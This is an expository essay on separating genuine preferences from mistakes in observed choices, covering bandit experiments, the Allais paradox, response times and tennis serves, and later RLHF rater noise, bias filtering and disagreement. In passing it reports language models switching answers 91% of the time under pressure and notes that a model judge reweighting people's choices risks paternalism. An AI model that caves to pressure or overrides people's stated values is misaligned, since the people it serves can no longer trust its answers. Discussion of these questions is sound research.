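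Both tests suit the method because the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge and the researchers could set reasonable limits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually. More demonstrators also help less when everyone shares a bias. If all the diners order cake when they are tired, adding a thousand more who do the same won't show whether they want it.

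## Evidence that goes beyond watching choices

When watching more people doesn't help, the linguists' four tests for an error suggest what else to consider. Each test uses something besides what people ordinarily say: their second thoughts, what they can work out with pencil and paper, a limit that psychologists have measured separately, or the simplicity of the whole explanation. Researchers have tried similar approaches for choices, but they still have to make assumptions about what people want.

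### Changing what happens to the person

Giving someone a pencil is an intervention that shows whether their behaviour changes as the memory explanation predicts. *From Observation to Intervention*, by Biechy and colleagues, studies a harsher intervention, in which the observer deliberately makes things go wrong.

The setting is a *multi-armed bandit*. Suppose a woman eats at one of several cafés each day, and each café has a fixed chance of serving her a good meal. She doesn't know these chances, so she keeps a belief about each café. The belief Beta(5, 1) means she expects a good meal with probability 5/6. Each good meal at a café adds 1 to the first number, and each bad meal adds 1 to the second. To decide where to eat, she draws a random guess at each café's quality from her belief about it and goes to the café with the highest guess. This rule, called *Thompson sampling*, leads her to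 try cafés she is unsure about but to settle on good ones. The observer sees where she eats, but not how good the meals were or how good she thought they were.

Now suppose that she has a fixed distortion. A good meal seems good to her with probability u, and a bad meal seems good with probability v. A café with a true chance μ of serving a good meal will then seem good with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

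In one of the paper's simulations, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, so options with true chances of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35 seem to have chances of 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. An unbiased woman in another town, where the second set of numbers gives the true chances, would behave in the same way as the biased woman. If both women start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to choose each café on the first day. If they choose the same café, they are equally likely to record a good meal. If they also record the same thing, they have the same beliefs on the second day, and the same reasoning applies to every later day. Every sequence of choices is therefore as likely for one woman as for the other.

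So any test based on choices alone will either miss the biased woman at least half the time or wrongly flag the unbiased one as biased at least half the time. In simulations, standard statistical classifiers and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better than guessing. One simulated user had u at 0.3 and v at 0.8, so bad outcomes seemed good to them more often than good ones did. This user tends to settle on the worst option, and their choices look just like those of someone who has found the best one.

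The result assumes that the observer doesn't know how good the options are. An observer who knew that the first woman's favourite café served good meals 60% of the time, not 51%, could in principle detect her bias. The assumption is realistic for a helper that has to guess how much somebody enjoys things, but less realistic where outcomes are public, such as whether a train was late.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. Biechy and colleagues assume that a confirmation-biased user always notices successes, but notices a failure with probability at most C(1 − m)^p, where m is the success rate they expect and p is greater than 1. The more confident the user is, the fewer failures they notice, which makes them even more confident. They can get stuck on a bad option forever. In one simulation, users initially expected one option to work about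 67% of the time and each of the others 25% of the time. The first option actually worked 50% of the time, and the best of the others worked 80% of the time. About 46% of the biased users got stuck on the first option.

The observer can expose this bias by making the favourite option fail many times in a row and checking whether the woman goes back to it. Suppose her belief about a café is Beta(5, 1) and she then has 16 bad meals there. If she is unbiased, her belief becomes Beta(5, 17), so she expects a good meal only 23% of the time and will probably go elsewhere. If she mistakes every bad meal for a good one, her belief becomes Beta(21, 1), so she expects a good meal 95% of the time and will almost certainly return.

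In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to classify 95% of users correctly, far fewer than the 260 the theorem guarantees will suffice. A gentler version lets users choose freely and makes the option fail whenever they pick it. This version took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had about 10 failures each instead of 16.

These results look better than they are, because the main test used an extremely biased user. With C at 0.01 and p at 2, this user would notice the first failure less than once in 3,000 times. With C at 4, the user notices about one failure in nine at the start, which is presumably still less often than most people notice a bad meal. In that milder test, accuracy didn't reach the same level within 600 rounds.

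The test can also fail completely for a fixed distortion. If someone overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v is 0), forced failures look the same to them as to an unbiased person, so the observer learns nothing. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify a fixed distortion when v is above 0, and whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias.

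Even a clear result needs interpretation. A woman who goes back to a restaurant after 16 bad meals may be loyal to the owner, or she may go to see her friends. The test shows a bias only if we assume that she goes for the food.

Forced failures also raise an ethical problem because they harm and deceive the person, whereas a pencil helps them whatever the experimenter learns. Most of the people tested may be unbiased. If one user in ten is biased and the test is right 95% of the time for both groups, about a third of the people it flags will be unbiased. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that identifying a bias doesn't mean correcting it. They recommend tests with consent, low stakes and evidence that people can check for themselves. For instance, a helper could show someone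 a record of bad meals they really had.

We could give the original diner a nap before lunch on randomly chosen days. If she then ordered fruit, we would know that tiredness causes her to choose cake, rather than something else about the days when she is tired. But all three readings of her lunches predict this result, so we still wouldn't know which lunches were mistakes.

### Asking people to reconsider

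Linguists often rely on speakers to reject their own slips on reflection. Psychologists and economists have tried this with the Allais problem, which Maurice Allais published in 1953. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and you choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
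| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whether you choose A or B, and the same whether you choose C or D. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. In *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, Weber describes the 89% chance of $1 million as a common consequence that should have no effect on preference. Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice included this principle, broke it himself when he first saw the problem, and then decided he had made an error.

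Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would agree with Savage. They gave people a version of the problem, showed them an argument for the choice they hadn't made, and asked them to choose again. The most common response still broke the principle. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the arguments changed some people's minds about which choice was rational, and treat this as evidence that such judgements depend on how the issue is presented.

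Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a conclusion closer to Savage's in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They asked people which general rules, or axioms, they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them a financial incentive to answer truthfully. People then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, withdraw the endorsement, or leave the conflict alone. They ran the experiment with 224 people in a laboratory and recruited another 500 online for a shorter version. Many people wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit.

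Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered control axioms to help show whether people will endorse any rule that sounds official. In one group, 60% of people endorsed all six standard axioms and 64.5% endorsed none of the controls, but only 39% did both. The endorsements are therefore informative, but not everyone distinguished well between the standard axioms and the controls.

This design is fairer than arguing with people about their choices, because they can keep the choice and drop the rule. But it could still create the preference it seems to reveal. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, describes both this approach and confronting people directly as involving some kind of "education" or "preaching". An axiom sounds attractive in the abstract, and someone who has just endorsed it may change their lottery choices to avoid looking inconsistent. By contrast, a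 speaker can correct "the key to the cabinets are" without first being taught the rule for agreement.

We also can't tell from the axiom which choice was the mistake. Someone who chose A and D can become consistent by changing to A and C or to B and D, and these changes imply different attitudes to risk. They might also have a good reason to keep both choices. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million could feel much worse than drawing it when they would probably have won nothing anyway. On this account, they chose A and D because they wanted to avoid that regret.

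We would have better evidence of an existing preference if people made the same correction without being shown the axiom, applied it to new problems, stuck to it weeks later, and reached the same answer when given different arguments. We could show the diner the record of her lunches, on some days when she is rested and on others when she is tired, and ask what she would change. If she wanted to replace the cakes in both states, it would look much more likely that she values fruit. We would still be assuming that she values what she endorses on reflection, but we would no longer have to assume that her judgment is more trustworthy when she is rested.

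### Measuring how long a choice takes

Response times provide evidence about how hard a choice was without relying on the choice itself. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) sets out a test showing how response times can reveal what someone values when their choices are noisy.

Suppose that each time the diner chooses, fruit seems better than cake by some amount D, which varies from day to day. She takes fruit if D is positive and cake if it is negative. Let d be the average of D, which represents how much more she really values fruit than cake. The theorem assumes that she decides faster when D is further from zero. The test compares how many times she took fruit and how many times she took cake within t seconds. If the fruit count is at least as high as the cake count for every t, then she values fruit at least as much as cake.

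To see why, note that a choice made within t seconds is one where D was at least some size z in either direction. The test therefore checks that P(D ≥ z) is at least P(D ≤ −z) for every z. The average of D is

d = ∫ [P(D ≥ z) − P(D ≤ −z)] dz

where z runs from zero to infinity. If the quantity in brackets is never negative, d can't be negative.

Counting choices alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose fruit seems better by 1 on 60 days and cake seems better by 3 on 40 days. She chooses fruit more often, but d is (60 × 1 − 40 × 3)/100, or −0.6, so on average she values cake more. She would choose cake faster than fruit, so fruit would fail the test at short times and cake at long ones. The observer would rightly withhold judgement, but one who assumed softmax would conclude that she prefers fruit.

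This is an improvement because it replaces an assumption about the shape of the noise with an assumption about speed that researchers can check. But the noise still has to average out to zero. If tiredness pushes the diner towards cake whenever she is tired at lunch, the push becomes part of d. Unless she was unusually quick the few times she chose fruit when tired, researchers using the test would conclude that she values cake when tired.

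A person may choose quickly because one option is clearly better for them, or because they didn't stop to think. A helper that took every quick choice as a sign of a strong preference could therefore give the most weight to impulsive choices. In their online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that mistakes, as they define them, correlated with response times.

### Tasks where the goal is known

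One way to tell values from mistakes is to study people's mistakes where we already know what they want. Similarly, linguists who blame memory for a bad sentence should measure memory with a different task, where everyone agrees on the right answer. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to professional tennis players. Rawat and Rust explain that the study can recover a server's beliefs because we can reasonably assume that the reward is 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it.

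A tennis server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right, or at the body, and has to be unpredictable. If the server has the best possible mix, all three directions should give the same chance of winning the point. Otherwise the server could gain by using the best one slightly more often. Anderson and colleagues found that the chances were unequal for most of the elite players they studied. They also calculated the best direction for each situation, assuming that the receiver didn't adapt. On hard courts, serving in those directions would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to about 94%.

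The gains are so large partly because small advantages accumulate. A server who goes from winning 50% of points to winning 55% goes from winning 50% of games to about 62%. In practice, an opponent would notice the change and respond, so the researchers don't advise players to adopt these strategies.

To find out why the players fall short, the researchers worked out which beliefs would make the players' serves sensible, and compared these beliefs with how often each kind of serve succeeded. If Andy Murray had planned the whole game perfectly, his serves to Djokovic would make sense only if he expected to win about 58% of his service games, but he won 72%. If he thought only about winning the current point, his serves would fit much more realistic expectations. For most players, the researchers concluded that the main problem was false beliefs about which serves work, not an inability to act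 on their beliefs. The researchers could use the serves as evidence against a planner because they weren't also free to adjust the reward.

Other researchers disagree about whether there is much to explain. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the theory very closely. Anderson and colleagues reply that tests of individual points are too weak to detect small differences that add up over a game.

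Even in professional tennis, the players' goal may not be fully known. In *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, Dupuy (2026) uses data from the same public project but assumes that players choose perfectly and may care how they win. A safer serve leads to more long rallies, which players may enjoy. Under these assumptions, 119 of 151 players gave extra weight to points won through rallies. Playing only to win would raise their chance of winning a point on serve by about 0.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000.

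Anderson and colleagues treat playing below one's best as a mistake, while Dupuy treats it as a taste, so when we are unsure what players find rewarding, we again can't tell which it is. The size of the effect helps here. A server who lost 0.4 more points in 100 would lose only about one more service game in 100, far less than the gap for Nadal. The two studies also look at different decisions, since Dupuy considers how risky a serve is, not where it goes. A love of rallies is therefore unlikely to explain most of what Anderson and colleagues found.

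We may learn little about a person's choices elsewhere from a bias measured on a tennis court. Nadal's false beliefs about serving to Djokovic have no obvious equivalent when he chooses what to eat. Results differ even between sports. Anderson and colleagues cite strong evidence that footballers choose the direction of penalty kicks well, but evidence that baseball pitchers choose their pitches badly and that American football teams make poor decisions about when to kick.

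An observer who uses a known-goal task to interpret other choices has to assume that the same weakness affects both. If the diner plays worse chess when she is tired, that suggests tiredness makes it harder for her to calculate. It doesn't show that tiredness gives her a craving she would rather not have, and choosing between fruit and cake takes little calculation. A task with a known goal in which she has to resist temptation would be a closer match.

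### Looking inside

Two people can make the same choice for opposite reasons, and how they reached it may show the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice can either fold and give up the money or call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. She calls.

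Alice may be calling because she wants to win money. Bob could be holding any of 990 pairs of cards and only one beats her, so by the cards alone she is almost certain to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. In that case, she has judged from his confidence that he probably has the tens, and she calls because she expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is rational under either.

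Armstrong and Mindermann give a short algorithm for each of Alice's possible motives. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. If we could see which algorithm Alice was running, we could tell what she wanted, even though both lead her to call.

In practice, we could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. If she called with a hand she knew would lose, most people would conclude that she wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret people this way.

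To read the algorithm, we also need to know what its parts stand for. Suppose the number in the second algorithm is Bob's chance of winning, not Alice's. Then the same code means that Alice takes Bob's confidence for a bluff, thinks he will probably lose, and calls to take his money. We have changed only the label on one number, but Alice's motive is now the reverse. Philosophers and computer scientists call the question of what gives symbols their meaning the *symbol grounding problem*. The problem is harder for a brain, which doesn't come with labels.

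Testing what changes the number could help. If it rises when Alice gets better cards, and she bets more in other hands when it is high, the simplest explanation is probably that it represents her chance of winning and that she wants to win. Linguists similarly prefer the grammar that explains the most sentences with the fewest special conditions. Simplicity is a more persuasive argument here than it was for behaviour alone, because the explanation has to fit the steps between the cards and the call as well as the call itself. Someone could still devise a strange set of labels that fits all the steps.

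A scan of the diner's brain might similarly show a signal that gets stronger when she is tired and sees cake. Before using the signal to order her lunch, a helper would need to know whether it represents how much she will enjoy the cake, how strongly she feels drawn to it, or only how much it has caught her attention. Even if the signal represented enjoyment, the helper would have to decide how to weigh her enjoyment against her health.

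## Mistakes in the human feedback that trains language models

Developers of language models usually know much less about their raters than we know about the diner. In RLHF, they typically show a rater two answers to a prompt and record which one the rater prefers. They then train a separate reward model to score each answer, assuming that raters choose between answers by softmax. If beta is 1 and 75 raters in 100 prefer A, the reward model learns to score A about 1.1 higher than B, and the other 25 choices count as random error. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

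Those 25 people may have misread the answers, had no real opinion, or wanted something different from the majority. Several papers from 2026 try to tell these cases apart.

### Ratings that may not express a preference

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of rating, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored language models' replies.

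| Kind of rating | Reply | Scores from one person | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | A friendly response to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or count it for less |
| Preference made up on the spot | A neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | Improve the question and be cautious |
| Fault in the measurement | A response that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
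| Genuine preference, perhaps unsettled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the rater having no opinion, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to measurement faults, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these shares don't measure how common each kind is overall.

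The shares also depend on the researchers' judgement. They put all 18 cases of greetings and small talk in the "no opinion" group because they couldn't think of a preference someone might have about them. But a person might enjoy a cheerful greeting at first and find it irritating after hearing it ten times.

Their other check uses a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar requests and judged that in three of them both requests meant the same thing. A rater's two scores for these three pairs still differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. It's hard to see a considered view in the scores of one rater, who gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request about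 manipulating its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

In the other four pairs, the researchers judged that one request was worse, and 7.9% of the time a rater scored the milder one more than 15 points higher. Some of these ratings may be reasonable. One pair was about objects that people use to injure themselves, and the researchers expected less concern about the request whose writer said they wanted to avoid the risks. But that writer also asked specifically about household items, and a rater might not have believed the stated motive. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent or worse, and the researchers acknowledge that independent checks would help.

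### Removing the inconsistent raters

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

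Li and colleagues tested the verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters and checking whether most of them rated a prompt as harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, which may be where the figure in the abstract comes from. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, so removing half the raters at random might also have changed some verdicts.

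A bigger problem is how this test measures inconsistency. It doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts. Instead, it takes all the prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for random prompts from the same rater

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But the prompts range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme.

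For example, two people, Ana and Ben, might each rate five prompts about self-harm and five about privacy. Ana reacts to the topic, and gives the self-harm prompts 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 and the privacy prompts 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. Ben considers what each request would make possible, and gives the prompts in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Ana's ratio is below 0.1 and Ben's is slightly above 1, so the filter would keep Ana and drop Ben. Yet Ben may be the better judge, and each might repeat their scores exactly if asked again.

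Even a filter based on identical prompts could remove people whose values are real but unsettled. Someone who scores the reply about Kanye West at 87 and later at 54 may care about both balance and frankness and weigh them differently on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also say it is an open question whether filtering would improve the reward model.

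It seems better to discard doubtful ratings than to discard people, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) takes this approach. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI replies after three days, and preferred the same reply only 68% of the time. Judgements that one reply was "slightly better" were less stable, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had found one reply "much better". This should remove a lot of noise, but it also removes the close comparisons, where people's values are most likely to conflict.

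### Asking a language model which choices are biased

Another approach is to keep every choice but give some of them less weight. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set beta separately for each choice:

beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which beta falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For the larger of their two datasets, they used a θ of 0.4 and a k of 30. A choice with a D of 0.2 gets a beta of 0.998, while one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002. If the reward model initially scores the two answers in each comparison equally, the trusted choice affects it about 400 times as strongly as the suspect one.

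The language model judges the person's chosen answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids a well-known trap keeps their full influence. In a comparison on the smaller dataset, judging only the question was no better than using a fixed beta.

Both datasets contain questions that can lead people into known errors. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, each with a correct answer. CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases, and Horter and colleagues treated as correct the option that the dataset's own measure scores as least biased. They simulated human preferences instead of collecting them, with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer.

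| Language model | Correct answers on CogBias | Correct answers on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.4% | About 41% |
| Trained with beta fixed at 1 | 1.8% | About 10% |
| Trained with a separate beta for each choice | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The improvement over a fixed beta is very large, and on CogBias it persisted even when biased labels outnumbered correct ones five to one. The gain on BRU over the untrained model could be due to chance, because the test had only 21 questions.

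However, nearly all the information about which answer was right came from the judge. On every question, three-quarters of the simulated labels favoured the wrong answer, so a reward model that weighted them equally could only learn the wrong answers. On CogBias, results for the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed beta. Results for the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy improved by at most 1 point. The judge was wrong more often than right on some biases, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its verdicts.

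This is a sensible way to use a judge when questions have right answers, such as the odds on the next toss of a fair coin, but it is harder to apply to values. One of the biases in BRU is the sunk cost fallacy, continuing with something because of what you have already spent on it. Someone who sits through a dull play because they paid for the ticket may be committing this fallacy, or they may dislike leaving things unfinished. Telling which requires knowing what the person cares about, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. Success on these datasets therefore doesn't show that the method can recognise a mistaken value.

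Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. This defence works well for probability puzzles, but it wouldn't help much with the question about Kanye West.

The judge may also be biased. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tested 45 language models for eight cognitive biases, notes that models tend to pick up human biases from their training text. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), models chose between two answers and were then explicitly pressured to change their choice. The median model switched 91% of the time. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may switch less often, but anyone using a language model as a judge should check whether its verdicts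 depend on how they ask.

### Raters' working conditions

Employers can record when raters started work, how many breaks they took and what they had been reading, so it may be possible to measure what affects raters separately from their choices, as linguists try to do with memory. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit based on this idea. They suspect that raters under sustained strain, for example from heavy workloads or hours of reading about abuse, come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and postpone advice.

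In one of their illustrations, 20% of ratings come from people under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting reply. If raters would otherwise split evenly, 53% of ratings will favour that reply, and the reward model will score it 0.12 higher. Hiring more raters to work in the same conditions won't remove this shift.

Training can then magnify the shift. Developers reward the language model for high scores but penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty's strength is 0.1, a score advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over the other one by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

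Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All these numbers are hypothetical, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't tested any raters. They cite evidence of strain among people who do similar work, mostly content moderation, and say that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. Their planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, to find out whether their measures of comforting language are reliable. The pilot can't show that strain caused any difference between the versions. Showing this would require employers' records or experiments comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. They only suggest such experiments, which they note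 would need ethical review.

If such an experiment found that the same raters preferred comforting replies after a hard shift and practical ones after a rest, we would still have to decide which choices to trust, as with the diner. A rested rater is probably better at checking a calculation, but one who has just finished a hard shift may know better what a distressed person needs to hear.

### Disagreement as evidence of different values

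Many researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault in the data. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question can have several acceptable answers. Malaysians might say that their country became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, or in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

Twenty Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts on local topics. Three of them saw each prompt and marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, more than one reply won a majority, so a developer who kept only the most popular reply would discard another that most people accepted.

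This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants accepted 65% of the replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had more than one majority-approved reply. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some participants gave coherent local or practical grounds for accepting replies that a single-winner rule would discard.

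Letting people accept several replies also reveals a weakness in the usual method of asking them to choose between two. Someone who finds both acceptable may choose one this week and the other next week. A consistency check would count the change as a mistake, although it isn't one.

Raters with different backgrounds also disagree in partly predictable ways, which random error alone wouldn't produce. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more toxic behaviour online tended to rate requests as more harmful, while more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. Raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Adapting models to individual raters improved predictions significantly, but some of that improvement may come from learning how each person uses a 100-point scale rather than what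 they value.

Raters often disagree because their preferences differ, not because one of them made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases where raters disagreed about AI replies and found that common causes included length, layout, personal taste and whether the AI should have refused. For example, a rater who prefers short replies isn't making an error just because most people prefer long ones.

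Some people who disagree with the majority have misread the question. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that three raters per post are too few to separate different standards from noise. Asking the same people again would help, because someone who repeats a minority answer is probably not just careless. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a consistent rater may have understood the question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, developers may need to rewrite the question before concluding that the two have different values.

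### Who decides what counts as a mistake

| Method | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | The majority of raters, one comparison at a time |
| Filtering out inconsistent raters | The researchers who choose the measure of inconsistency and the cut-off |
| Lowering beta for biased choices | The language model, corrected by the people who label its examples |
| Auditing working conditions | Whoever decides which conditions produce trustworthy judgements |
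| Accepting several answers | The raters, although researchers decide how much support an answer needs |

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would give raters even less authority. It argues that AI developers should put an objective minimum standard first, even though this would rule out many real preferences, including coherent ones. Whoever wrote the standard would then be overruling people's values rather than correcting mistakes about them.

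Developers could also show raters their own conflicting scores and ask which they stand by. An experiment by Wu suggests that this needs care. Fifty people chose between AI replies and then explained their choices, but in 200 trials the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. They couldn't see the two replies side by side while explaining their choices, so a fairer review would show both again without saying which one the person had picked before.
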